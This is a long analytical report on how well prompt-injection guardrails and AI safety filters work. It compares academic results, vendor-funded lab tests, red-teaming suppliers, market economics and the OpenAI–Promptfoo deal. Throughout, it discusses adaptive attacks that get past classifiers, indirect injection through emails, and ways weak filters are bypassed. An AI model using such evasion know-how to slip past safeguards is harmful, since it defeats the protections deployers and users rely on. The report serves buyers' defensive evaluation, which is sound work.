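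Layering safeguards can still be worthwhile. In one setting of the email contest, far fewer teams got past all the filters together than got past the text classifier alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks on two small, old models, and their stack included several safeguards that did almost nothing. A second layer is easier to justify when it has proved useful alone and causes few extra refusals. Nasr and colleagues found that adding filters didn't stop their adaptive attacks.

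### Why one filter gets such different results

Three of the studies tested version 2 of Protect AI's injection classifier, which is also the default detector in the free toolkit LLM Guard. Comparing their results helps separate the quality of the classifier from the effects of the test conditions.

| Study | Attacker | Texts | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinrele and Gowda | Static | Conventional injections and ordinary prompts | 1% false positive rate | Among the best detectors tested |
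| Akinrele and Gowda | Static | Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 1% false positive rate | Detects no attacks |
| Heimann and colleagues | None | Clean commercial contracts | Default | Flags 61% of contracts |
| Nasr and colleagues | Static | Agent tasks | Filter's own setting | 15% of attacks succeed |
| Nasr and colleagues | Adaptive | Agent tasks | Filter's own setting | 90% of attacks succeed |

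Only the attacker changed between the last two rows, so it explains the difference in results. The attacker also explains some of Alotaibi and Ahmed's results. Their filter for unnatural text blocked all 100 prompts from an attack that adds a string of gibberish but none of the 100 from an attack that uses fluent sentences, so an advertisement could accurately cite either figure.

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the texts used in the tests. In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda compared many kinds of detector on several collections and found that no kind was best on all of them. Large pretrained classifiers did best on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies did best when the harmless prompts contained suspicious wording. Even one of the researchers' better models detected only 31% of the conventional injections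 at a 5% false positive rate.

The same threshold can produce very different false positive rates on different kinds of text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their internal monitors to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A deployer that copies a vendor's recommended threshold gets the vendor's false positive rate only if its traffic resembles the vendor's test data.

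The best product can also depend on how many false alarms a buyer will tolerate. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source tools, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, on 11,000 prompts that tried to make an assistant reveal its instructions. They recommend Vigil to users who need the fewest false positives and Rebuff for average needs. Vigil and Rebuff also plant a secret word in the instructions and raise an alarm if it appears in an answer, but Gakh and Bahsi found that this check, as implemented, did not detect leaks effectively.

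A deployer can use the same three conditions to decide which published result applies. For an assistant that reads contracts from a company's business partners, the clean-contract figures are the most relevant, and Protect AI's version 2 would be a poor choice at its default setting. For a public agent that can spend money, an adaptive test is more relevant. If no study resembles the deployer's situation, testing the product on a few hundred of the deployer's own harmless documents would be enough to show whether false alarms are likely to be a serious problem, though it wouldn't measure missed attacks.

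### Few of these tests cover paid products

Nearly all this evidence concerns models that anyone can download. Heimann and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Gakh and Bahsi, Alotaibi and Ahmed, and Young tested no commercial filtering service. Nasr and colleagues tested one, the 2025 version of Google's Model Armor. Google may have improved it since, and attackers can now use much stronger models to write their attacks.

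*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tests four commercial services (Model Armor, Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI Moderation and Lakera Guard) on safety in South-East Asian languages, so it is most useful to companies with customers there. Such products are hard to compare partly because they use different scales. Azure's service gives a severity from 0 to 7, Model Armor a level from 0 to 3, and Lakera one of five verbal grades. The researchers had to convert these to a common scale, and a filter with only four possible scores, such as Model Armor, can't be set to an exact false positive rate.

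Young excluded commercial services because their terms of use restrict adversarial testing, so the results for free filters are only a rough guide to paid ones. A paid service may combine several detectors and receive frequent updates, which could make it much better than a free classifier from 2024. But Model Armor, the only paid filter in the adaptive tests, let through about as many attacks as the free ones.

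## Can testing laboratories and buyers verify the claims?

Commercial laboratories have started to test the paid guardrails that academic studies mostly leave out. But as of early December 2026, the most detailed public result covers a single product, and its vendor hired the laboratory. Two laboratories have announced broader programmes but seem not to have published results for any guardrail. For now, a buyer would probably learn more by running its own tests for three weeks than from anything a laboratory has released.

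### F5's 98.36%

In March 2026, F5 (2026) announced that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%, in a test by SecureIQLab, a testing company. F5 almost certainly paid for the test. It writes that it "engaged" the laboratory but had no part in designing or running the test, which would mean SecureIQLab chose the attacks. F5 doesn't explain on its public pages where the attacks came from or mention any attacker who adjusted to the filter's responses. It offers the full report to people who fill in a contact form.

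Even if the laboratory worked independently, F5 could choose whether to advertise the result. A vendor that commissions a test can usually keep a bad score to itself. If ten vendors commissioned tests and only the three with the best scores published them, buyers would overestimate the products on the market even though all three reports were honest. Nothing suggests that F5 has hidden a worse result, but with any commissioned test, buyers can't rule out that the vendor has done so.

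F5 doesn't give a false positive rate for AI Guardrails, which is the most serious omission. The published result could come from a filter that hardly ever blocks honest users' requests or from one that blocks a tenth of them.

F5 cites its 19,679 attacks, which its summary page rounds up to "20K+", as a reason for statistical confidence. If the attacks were all independent, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, but it would be wider if many were variations on a few hundred texts. The count also doesn't measure how the filter would handle new kinds of attack, which the guard models in Young's study handled worst.

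The overall score also averages ten categories with different results. The filter blocked 99.72% of attempts to produce toxic output, 99.33% of prompt injections and 95.7% of attempts to produce unsafe output. At 99.33%, about one prompt injection in 150 gets through. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 49% chance of getting at least one past the filter, though that prompt would still have to work on the model behind it.

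### Why the same page gives 99.33% and 95%

F5's announcement also gives a lower figure for prompt injection, 95%, from a second SecureIQLab test, which F5 describes in more detail on a separate page.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI Guardrails alone | AI Guardrails together with F5's web firewall |
| Size | 19,679 attacks | About 2,000 attacks and harmless requests, in roughly 40 test cases |
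| Other traffic | Not described | Business traffic running in the background |
| Prompt injections blocked | 99.33% | 95% |
| False positive rate | Not given | 6.6% for the web firewall; not given for AI Guardrails |

The share of prompt injections that got through was about seven times as high in the second test. F5 doesn't explain the difference, but the attacks in the second test may have been harder. F5's summary of the first test describes the 99.33% as a result for *direct* prompt injection, while the second test used a category from OWASP's list of risks that also includes indirect injection.

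Chance could also explain the lower score, depending on how many prompt injections the second test included, which F5 doesn't report. If there were 20, a single miss would produce a score of 95%, and a filter that really blocks 99.33% of injections would miss at least one about 13% of the time. If there were 100, that filter would score 95% or lower in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

In the second test, F5's web firewall alone scored 19% against attacks on language models, and adding AI Guardrails raised the score to 97%. This is good evidence that an ordinary web firewall is no substitute for a guardrail. It doesn't show whether F5's guardrail is better than a rival's, or how many of the blocked attacks the model would have resisted without the guardrail.

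### SecureIQLab's test of many vendors

SecureIQLab has also planned a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a test that the laboratory funds itself. The laboratory considered 18 products, including those of F5, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point, Cloudflare and Google. The list leaves out Amazon's and Microsoft's filters and all the free tools, so many buyers couldn't use the results to judge whether a specialist product is better than what they already have.

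The plan has 32 scenarios, of which 24 are attacks or other security failures. The other eight measure false positives with harmless requests that look suspicious, such as training material about prompt injection, a long contract to summarise, and a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. All products run on the settings their vendors recommend, which is sensible because many buyers never change the defaults.

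The attacks are partly adaptive. Testers run prepared scripts and also try to evade each filter by hand, sometimes over several messages. The plan doesn't specify how many hours or attempts to spend on the manual work, so testers could try harder to evade one product than another.

The scores will need careful reading because they also reward record-keeping:

| What the product does | Score |
|---|---|
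| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs it but lets it through | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

Blocking counts for 75% of the score and logging for 25%, so a product that logged everything but blocked nothing would still score 25%. Logs help a company investigate an incident, but a buyer who wants the detection rate will have to look for it separately. The test also excludes stand-alone firewalls for agents and MCP servers, the kind of product AIR Security sells.

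Vendors can see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. During this period they can ask to withdraw, but only on narrow grounds, such as the product not yet being on general sale. If SecureIQLab grants the request after testing the product, the report will list it as "Tested, not published". Readers would at least know that a result is missing, which they wouldn't with a commissioned test.

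SecureIQLab sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. This gives it some reason to score generously, since a vendor with a poor score has little use for the licence. But it has published unflattering results under a similar arrangement. Its self-funded test of cloud firewalls found a 62-point gap across 12 vendors.

SecureIQLab registered the guardrail test with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose standard requires testers to treat products equally and to disclose conflicts of interest and the source of funding. The standard covers fair conduct, so a test could comply and still use easy attacks. AMTSO's listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives a publication date of 20 July 2026, but SecureIQLab appears not to have published any results by early December. The plan allows the dates to change, for instance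 to suit vendors' availability, so the delay isn't evidence that the products did badly.

### NSS Labs and the vendors who helped it

NSS Labs, another testing company in Austin, began with advice for buyers. In March 2026 it published two white papers it had developed with F5, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* lists two authors and five other contributors: two from F5, two from Amazon and one from Microsoft.

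Companies that help write the criteria could steer them towards their own products' strengths, but the advice is demanding. It calls for vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and the false positives that come with a given detection rate. It also recommends that buyers request demonstrations on their own document-retrieval systems and ask what happens when the filter times out. It lists "The model handles it" as one of the answers that should worry a buyer.

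F5's own advertising does not follow this advice. On the day the papers came out, F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) acknowledged that the field lacks widely accepted standards for testing whether these controls work. Five days later, F5 announced its 98.36% figure without giving a false positive rate.

NSS Labs also announced a testing programme in March and published the test method in April. NSS Labs (2026) plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations in eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, agents' use of tools, and speed. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, so they can't tune their products to pass. Keysight, a maker of test equipment, is helping to build and run the tests.

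NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its vendor publicly documents. This is fair to specialized products, since a filter sold only to detect prompt injection shouldn't fail for not masking credit card numbers. But it makes overall scores hard to compare. Suppose one product claims to stop only direct prompt injection and blocks 98% of it. A second product blocks the same share of direct attacks, but also claims to stop indirect ones and blocks 80% of those. The second product does more, yet a simple average gives it 89%. A vendor could therefore raise its score by removing a weak feature from its documentation. NSS Labs says it doesn't aim to name a single winner and will show which capabilities each product supports, so buyers should read that list before the score.

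NSS Labs reports in *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* that it has begun testing these products. In late July 2026, its list of recent research included the test method but no results for any guardrail.

NSS Labs' tests of other security products suggest what a full result could contain. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) reports that a cloud security service blocked 311 of 317 attacks on software flaws and 4,807 of 4,873 malware samples. It wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples, or 0.4%. NSS Labs offers the full report for free. A guardrail vendor could publish the same kinds of figures without revealing anything useful to attackers.

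Bad results can also prompt vendors to fix their products. In November 2025, NSS Labs (2026) tested seven company firewalls, whose scores ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%. Attackers could get past two of them, from Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, by disguising their traffic, and both products received a "Caution" rating. Both vendors released fixes within three weeks, and both products passed a retest. A retest mainly shows that a vendor has fixed the weaknesses the laboratory told it about, so a guardrail that failed and then passed would still need testing against new attacks.

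### China's "AI firewall" standard

China has a standard and a product that has passed it, but both may fall outside the market this report covers. The Eastday (东方网) news article *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026) reports the first test results under T/CCIA006-2026, a set of security requirements for AI firewalls. A laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute ran the tests, and Huawei's HiSecEngine USG6855G was among the first products to pass.

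The article reads like an advertisement and gives no scores, attack counts or false positive rate. It describes a network firewall that uses AI to recognise malicious traffic, including attacks that criminals generated with AI. The article doesn't mention prompt injection or show that the firewall can protect a chatbot or an email assistant, though the standard itself may cover more. A buyer who sees "certified AI firewall" in a brochure should first find out whether the product protects AI systems or only uses AI to filter traffic.

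### What anti-malware testing learned

Laboratories that test anti-malware software have dealt with the same problems for much longer. One of their remedies is to limit how many false alarms a product can raise and still pass. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) describes an award that requires at least 90% protection in two tests, no false alarms on business software and fewer than 50 on other clean software and websites. A product that blocked everything would fail. But 15 of the 16 products qualified in July 2026, so the award is more useful for avoiding a bad product than for choosing among good ones.

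It also matters whether laboratories publish poor results. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Factsheet Total AV Premium* (2026) gives the product 86% for protection and 94% for its handling of legitimate software. But in a 2026 test of tools that detect intrusions, AV-Comparatives (2026) listed only the products it certified and gave the others private feedback, so readers can't tell how many failed.

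Vendors can fund a test without ruining it if the laboratory picks the samples, keeps them secret beforehand, discloses who paid and publishes the failures. Picking the samples is harder for guardrails than for anti-malware software. A laboratory can run a suspicious file and watch what it does, but it can't always tell from the text of an email whether the request is an attack. Two honest laboratories could label the refund email from the first section differently and report different error rates for the same filter.

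### How to choose a red-teaming supplier

A buyer that wants its own test will probably need outside help. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* covers both human testers and automated tools, and separates simple systems such as chatbots from agents that use tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises the OWASP guide's warning signs. The right-hand column of the table suggests a way to check for each.

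| Warning sign | What the buyer can ask for |
|---|---|
| The supplier passes off a stock collection of jailbreaks as its own work | A past finding that depended on the details of one customer's system |
| It promises one-click testing or complete coverage | A written list of what the test leaves out |
| It examines only the model's answers, although the system can use tools | Logs of the tool calls and of any changes they caused |
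| It gives a severity score without explaining it | The formula, and enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack |

According to Help Net Security, OWASP considers it a good sign if a supplier can reproduce attacks that run over several messages, has a person check every serious finding, and explains what each failure would mean for the business. It also advises buyers to find out how long the supplier keeps their data and whether any of it goes to another company's model. This matters more than usual because a supplier's records amount to a list of working attacks on its customers.

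These criteria help a buyer reject weak suppliers but don't measure how good the remaining ones are. A buyer can test this by planting a few known flaws of varying difficulty in a test copy of the system and counting how many each supplier finds. If a supplier misses an easy one, a clean report from it is weak evidence that the system is secure.

Buyers should also check who is behind the advice they use. *KuppingerCole's AI guardrail playbook*, from F5, offers an analyst firm's framework for judging any guardrail vendor and uses F5's own product as the example.

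### Why not just check the filter in use?

A deployer can't tell how often a guardrail is wrong from the product's dashboard, which shows only what the filter decided. Someone has to read the messages to find the mistakes. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), who all work for Microsoft, point out in *CorrectGuard* that privacy promises and contracts often forbid staff to do this, and sometimes forbid giving the text to another model too.

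In tests on 13 public collections of texts with known correct answers, three freely available guard models missed, on average, between 46% and 59% of the texts they should have flagged and wrongly flagged between 6% and 10% of the harmless ones. A company using one of these models to filter private messages would have no direct way to find out that the filter was missing so much.

Faulkner and colleagues then tried to estimate the mistakes without human readers. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other collections and asked it whether each of the filter's decisions was correct. For the weakest filter, an IBM model that was right 58% of the time, GPT-5.4 judged 84% of the decisions correctly. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the best version of the checker judged 79% correctly, compared with 68% for assuming that the filter was always right. It beat that assumption on only six of the 13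 collections. When privacy rules limited the checker to a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each text, the gain was at most three percentage points.

The method could alert a deployer to a filter that is failing badly, but it isn't reliable enough to measure the filter's error rate for a particular company. To measure that, the company needs a set of messages that people are allowed to read.

### A trial that a buyer could run

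Before the office with the email assistant can judge whether a guardrail is worth buying, it has to decide which failures matter. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares this to a bank's choice between testing its locks and testing whether its staff can be deceived. The tools for one test can interfere with the other, and a thorough test of the wrong thing gives the bank false confidence. The office is most concerned about attacks from strangers who email it, so its trial should concentrate on indirect prompt injection.

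1. *Get permission.* Vendors' terms often restrict adversarial testing, so the contract for the trial should allow it and let the office share the results. NSS Labs' white paper treats resistance to meaningful testing as a sign that a vendor is immature.
2. *Collect harmless mail.* The office gathers 4,000 past messages that its staff may lawfully read, including contracts, security newsletters and messages in other languages. Two people check that none is an attack.
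3. *Limit false positives first.* The office decides that it can tolerate 0.5%. It uses 1,000 of the messages to find the strictest setting that stays within this limit, then measures the false positive rate on the other 3,000.
4. *Define 30 attack goals.* Examples are forwarding a confidential figure or marking a deadline reminder as read. All the data is invented, and the testers check the mailbox to see what happened, so no language model has to judge success.
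5. *Hire independent attackers.* Three testers with no ties to any guardrail vendor work for five days each, for a flat fee. They see how the assistant responds and can change their attacks, with a limit of 100 attempts per goal. They can use automated tools.
6. *Compare three set-ups.* The testers attack the assistant with no filter, with the filter, and with no filter but without the tools that change the mailbox or send mail. The third set-up shows how much protection the office could get for free.

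Testers learn as they go, so attacking the same goal on one set-up after another would make the last one look weakest. The office can avoid this by dividing up the goals:

| | No filter | With the filter | No filter, fewer tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | Goals 1–10 | Goals 11–20 | Goals 21–30 |
| Tester 2 | Goals 11–20 | Goals 21–30 | Goals 1–10 |
| Tester 3 | Goals 21–30 | Goals 1–10 | Goals 11–20 |

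Every set-up then faces all 30 goals and all three testers, but no tester attacks the same goal twice. Each tester should take the goals in random order, so that no set-up is attacked only when the testers are tired or inexperienced.

The report should give the number of goals achieved on each set-up, the typical number of attempts before the first success, and the false positive rate. It should also show how many of, say, 100 ordinary tasks the assistant completed on each set-up, since a filter or a missing tool can make the assistant less useful.

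With 30 goals, the trial can detect only large differences. If the testers achieved 27 goals without the filter and 12 with it, the filter almost certainly helped, but a drop from 20 to 17 could easily be chance. The trial would measure the false positive rate more precisely. If the filter flagged 15 of the 3,000 harmless messages, the true rate for similar mail would probably be between 0.3% and 0.8%, and if it flagged none, the rate would probably be below 0.1%.

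The office should write down in advance what result would persuade it to buy. It might require the filter to cut the number of successful goals by at least half within the 0.5% limit, and to provide a benefit that removing the tools would not. Otherwise it will be tempted to find a reason to approve the product someone has already chosen.

If testers charge $1,500 a day, 15 days would cost $22,500, plus the staff's own time. That is reasonable for a large company about to sign a three-year contract, but too much for many small ones. A small firm could run only the half of the test that uses harmless mail, or share the cost of the attacks with other firms that use the same assistant.

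The result applies to one version of the filter, the assistant and the model, so the office should repeat the attacks after a major change to any of them. It should hire new testers and withhold the old attack texts from the vendor until the retest is over, because the vendor could otherwise train the filter on them.

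## Why do weak claims survive in this market?

A guardrail vendor can advertise a detection rate that would fall sharply under a serious attack and still keep its customers, because customers rarely see the attacks the filter misses. The vendor usually knows more than the buyer about how it tested the product, and has little to gain from a harder test. A buyer who runs a harder test may have signed a contract that forbids publishing the results.

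### A quiet year proves little

After a company installs a filter, its staff soon learn how slow it is, what it costs and how often it blocks honest customers. They learn much less about the attacks it misses. An office manager who misses a contract deadline has no reason to suspect that a hidden instruction in an email caused the mistake. The logs may contain the evidence, but someone has to suspect an attack before they look for it.

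Suppose half the filters on the market are good and let through 10% of serious attacks, while the other half are poor and let through 60%. A company faces an average of one serious attack a year and notices one in five of those that succeed. It has a 98% chance of going a year without noticing a breach if its filter is good, and an 89% chance if its filter is poor. Such a year should raise the company's estimate that it bought a good filter from 50% to only about 52%. Ten such years would raise it to 73%, but the vendor would have replaced the product several times by then.

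The product's own reports can also make a weak filter look effective. In the earlier example of a million daily requests, the filter raised 10,097 alarms, of which 98 were for real attacks. A dashboard could present all 10,097 as "threats blocked", and a filter with more false alarms would then look more useful.

### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when only the sellers know which ones are good. Akerlof's main example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The same argument for guardrails, with invented prices, runs like this:

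1. A good filter is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs its maker $80,000 to supply. A poor one is worth $30,000 and costs $20,000. Half the filters on sale are good.
2. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, and good filters would cost between $80,000 and $100,000.
3. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer at most the average value, $65,000.
4. Makers of good filters would lose money at that price, so they leave the market or cut quality.
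5. Buyers realise that only poor filters remain and offer at most $30,000. Nobody sells a good filter any more, although buyers would gladly have paid enough for one.

If *q* is the share of filters that are good, their makers can stay in business only if:

100,000*q* + 30,000(1 − *q*) ≥ 80,000

This requires *q* to be at least 5/7, or about 71%. Good products can therefore survive among uninformed buyers if nearly everything on sale is good, but not if only half is.

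*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that buyers of security software have no reason to trust vendors' claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors then have little reason to invest in it. Guardrail vendors face an additional problem, because careful testing can make a product look worse. A vendor that pays for an adaptive test and reports a 70% detection rate has to compete with one that ran an old list of attacks and reports 99%.

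### Where the comparison breaks down

Akerlof's buyers offer less money because they know about the lemons. But a security officer who believes an advertised 99% might pay $100,000 for the poor filter in the example, and its maker would earn $80,000 on a product worth $30,000. Trusting buyers would make the market grow. A growing market fits the recent investment and nine-figure acquisitions better than Akerlof's shrinking one does, though some of that money paid for staff and growth plans.

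Akerlof also assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Anderson and Moore pointed out that software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are, and a guardrail maker that has run only static tests is in the same position. A maker that also sells an attack tool could easily find out more by using the tool on its own filter. Schulhoff claims that the filter breaks when a company does this.

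Products also can't be ranked on a single scale of quality, because a filter that is good for one deployer can be bad for another. Pelaseyed (2026), in *AI Guardrails Are Useless*, gives the example of an insurance company's agent. Standard filters try to stop the agent from revealing its hidden instructions, but the company could face lawsuits and fines if the agent gave insurance advice without a licence. Similarly, Protect AI's newer classifier would be a bad choice for a company that mostly handles contracts.

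Some buyers may be paying mainly to show that they took the risk seriously. A security officer can point managers and customers to a well-known product that the company has installed, however many attacks its filter catches. Many guardrails also come with logs and reports for monitoring and compliance, and Schulhoff himself considers products for those purposes "very important and useful".

### The test that sells the filter

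Schulhoff imagines a sale in which the vendor's attack tool gets a company's models to give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. The alarmed security officer then signs a large contract for a guardrail that supposedly catches almost all attacks. Schulhoff has no figures on how often sales go this way.

Every step of such a sale could be honest. The failures are real, and the filter may well block every prompt the officer has seen. But almost any model fails this kind of test, and some of the failures would do little harm, so the list doesn't show that this company needs a guardrail. The attack tool also found those prompts by attacking a system with no filter, so replaying them with the filter on is a static test, which doesn't show whether the filter would stop attacks adapted to it.

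In a fairer demonstration, the vendor would rerun the whole attack with the filter on. Suppose the tool first finds 200 prompts that work, and the filter blocks 190 of them. The officer sees a 95% improvement. But if the tool then finds 150 new prompts that work against the protected system with the same effort, the filter has cut successful attacks by only a quarter. A buyer should ask for this second run, which would cost the vendor little because it already owns the tool.

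Promptfoo offered both a test and a remedy before OpenAI bought it. In October 2025 it added reports that suggest fixes for the flaws it finds, and its *Release Notes* list "guardrail recommendations" among those fixes. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Promptfoo can also turn its findings into rules that block similar attacks on the deployed system, and it works with other companies' filters, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. Rules based on a deployer's own failures could be more useful than a generic filter. The deployer still needs someone other than Promptfoo to check whether the rules worked, or at least a second round of test attacks with the rules in place.

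Schulhoff sells live and self-paced courses, a certification exam, private red teaming, workshops and advice. In the post, Schulhoff first advises companies to hire or train an expert, and recommends Schulhoff's own course. But Schulhoff also says these attacks won't be a concern in "99% of cases", which weakens the case for buying security training. Without giving names, Schulhoff repeats complaints from people in the industry about misleading tests and products that work mainly in English, and says at least some of these complaints have also appeared on public forums. The post's conclusion that "guardrails don't work" is too strong, since the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests stopped most attacks.

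### "Marking your own homework"

Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* describes three ways a vendor can influence a buyer's trial. The vendor may supply a test full of well-known, obvious attacks. It may point to an independent benchmark, but vendors know the main benchmarks and have almost certainly made sure their products do well on them. Or it may invite the buyer to attack the filter. Many buyers don't know how to write a realistic attack, so they ask the vendor for help, and the vendor ends up helping to test its own product.

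The third route shows why a free trial may not solve the problem. A used-car buyer can have an independent mechanic inspect the car, but a company that has never dealt with prompt injection may not know what an independent tester should look for. It relies on the seller both for the product and for an idea of what a good product would do.

Mindgard writes that several customers came to it after finding that a filter performed much worse against motivated attackers than its vendor had claimed. It also says it has not yet seen a guardrail that its own adaptive methods can't bypass. It gives no names, detection rates or number of attempts, and companies that are happy with their filters have less reason to contact Mindgard. Still, its claim about bypassing guardrails is believable, because Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they tested.

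Mindgard also compares the industry to Volkswagen, whose cars polluted far more on the road than in emissions tests. The comparison goes further than Mindgard's evidence. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to detect the test, whereas Mindgard accepts that vendors may be telling the truth when they deny training on a benchmark. A filter can do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones even if nobody cheated.

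Mindgard makes its money from testing. Its *Master Services Agreement* describes automated or partly automated scans for weaknesses in customers' AI systems, and its article advises buyers to hire independent testers and keep testing after the purchase. Testing companies benefit when filters look weak, so their bias is the opposite of guardrail vendors'. The quality of their testing is also hard to judge, because customers don't see the flaws a tester missed.

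### What defenders of guardrails can reply

Among people who sell security for agents, Pelaseyed, chief technology officer of Superagent, comes closest to defending guardrails. Superagent had tested more than 50 agents by January 2026. A standard filter would have caught almost none of the flaws it found, because they depended on how each agent combined its tools and data. Pelaseyed calls most current guardrails "security theater" but thinks the idea is sound. In Pelaseyed's view, a good guardrail would have rules written for a particular agent and its legal obligations, and its maker would keep testing it against new attacks.

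This would address Mindgard's complaint about generic benchmarks, but it would make products even harder to compare, because no single laboratory score would apply to deployers with different rules. Tailored rules and constant testing are also close to what Superagent wants to sell.

Another reply is that critics expect too much of these products. A filter that stops crude attacks sent to thousands of inboxes could be worth its price even if a skilled attacker can beat it. Mindgard calls guardrails "a valuable layer of defence" when buyers choose them carefully. This is a good reason to buy a filter, but it doesn't excuse advertising a single detection rate without describing the attacker. A vendor that wanted to make this argument could publish separate rates for crude and adaptive attacks.

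F5 and other vendors have also responded with outside tests and advice for buyers, but F5's advertising fell short of the advice the company had helped write. Its marketing staff may not have read the advice, or F5 may have seen no commercial reason to follow it while its rivals didn't.

### OpenAI buys a company that tests its models

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo. Developers use Promptfoo's software to attack and compare models from OpenAI and its competitors, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 already used it. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies building and running agents. Neither side disclosed the price, but Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, reports that investors had valued the company at $86 million the year before.

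OpenAI promised to "continue building the open-source project", but didn't mention support for rival models in its announcement. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI also pledged on social media to keep the current licence, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

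The deal seems to have closed within a week. The first announcements described an agreement still subject to the usual closing conditions, but a 16 March update on the project's page says Promptfoo "has joined OpenAI". Neither company appears to have announced an exact closing date.

So far, the promises seem to have held. Promptfoo is still under the MIT licence and still advertises comparisons between GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Ecosyste.ms, a database of open-source software, lists a new release on 28 May, more than two months after the deal. An earlier release in the same series added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to the tool directory AppSec Santa. The record is short, though, and the promise to support rivals' models is the easiest to check.

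OpenAI gave Promptfoo a larger role in June, when it announced that it was winding down Evals, its own service for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead (OpenAI, 2026). Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, reports that OpenAI scheduled the hosted service to close on 30 November. A company that misses the deadline, Gonzales warns, might not notice that its tests have stopped running and could release untested software.

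Moving to Promptfoo makes customers more independent in one way, because it keeps each test in a file that developers can run on their own machines and point at another company's model. However, customers have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warns that scores may change and that any language-model judge needs checking again. A sudden improvement in scores after the move could come from the new judge.

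TinyFish's *Who Owns the Trust Layer*, a newsletter from an AI company, argues both for and against the deal. It says most teams skip red teaming because it takes place outside their normal work. Building a test into the platform would therefore lead to more testing, while an independent tool finds no flaws if nobody runs it. Against the deal, the newsletter notes that more than half the fees Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were for work other than auditing. Credit-rating agencies were also paid by the companies whose debt they rated, and they gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

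TinyFish mainly worries that the owner of a test influences which failures people look for. OpenAI could do this without falsifying any results, by putting less effort into attacks that work unusually well on its own models, perhaps unintentionally. An outsider could check for this by running Promptfoo and an unrelated tool such as garak on the same models. If OpenAI's models consistently ranked higher in Promptfoo than in the other tool, that would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of bias, because the tools also differ in other ways.

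The comparison with auditors is imperfect because investors had to trust Arthur Andersen's conclusions, while a Promptfoo user chooses the tests and can read every transcript. The MIT licence also lets others publish an independent copy if OpenAI neglects the project, as happened with LLM Guard. But they couldn't copy the cloud service that writes Promptfoo's first attacks, and the company that runs the service controls how it writes them. A company testing an assistant built on Claude should also consider whether it wants to send a description of that assistant to a service owned by Anthropic's competitor.

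Ashley (2026), in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, welcomes the deal because it gives companies a way to test agents before launch and explain their behaviour to auditors. But Ashley expects commercial pressure to test OpenAI's commitment to rival models, and advises companies that use several model suppliers to assess the risk of lock-in now. Ashley works for Futurum, an advisory firm that discloses business with many technology companies, including some named in the article. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security adviser to the agent project OpenClaw, thought the deal "made a lot of sense" but didn't know enough about it to say more. OpenClaw's founder had joined OpenAI the month before.

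OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These assessments don't give Promptfoo's users an independent check on the tool itself.

### Contracts that keep results private

Some contracts keep buyers from learning from each other's tests. An undated agreement from Palo Alto Networks, which bought Protect AI, forbids customers to "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" of its products. The ban also covers tests run by a contractor, such as a hired laboratory. Customers may still test the products and act on the results.

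The clause is older than the guardrail market. It also appears in Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2018), when the company mainly sold firewalls and similar products, so it can't have been a response to embarrassing tests of language model filters. The company has since issued newer terms, including Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), so customers should check whether the version that applies to them contains the ban.

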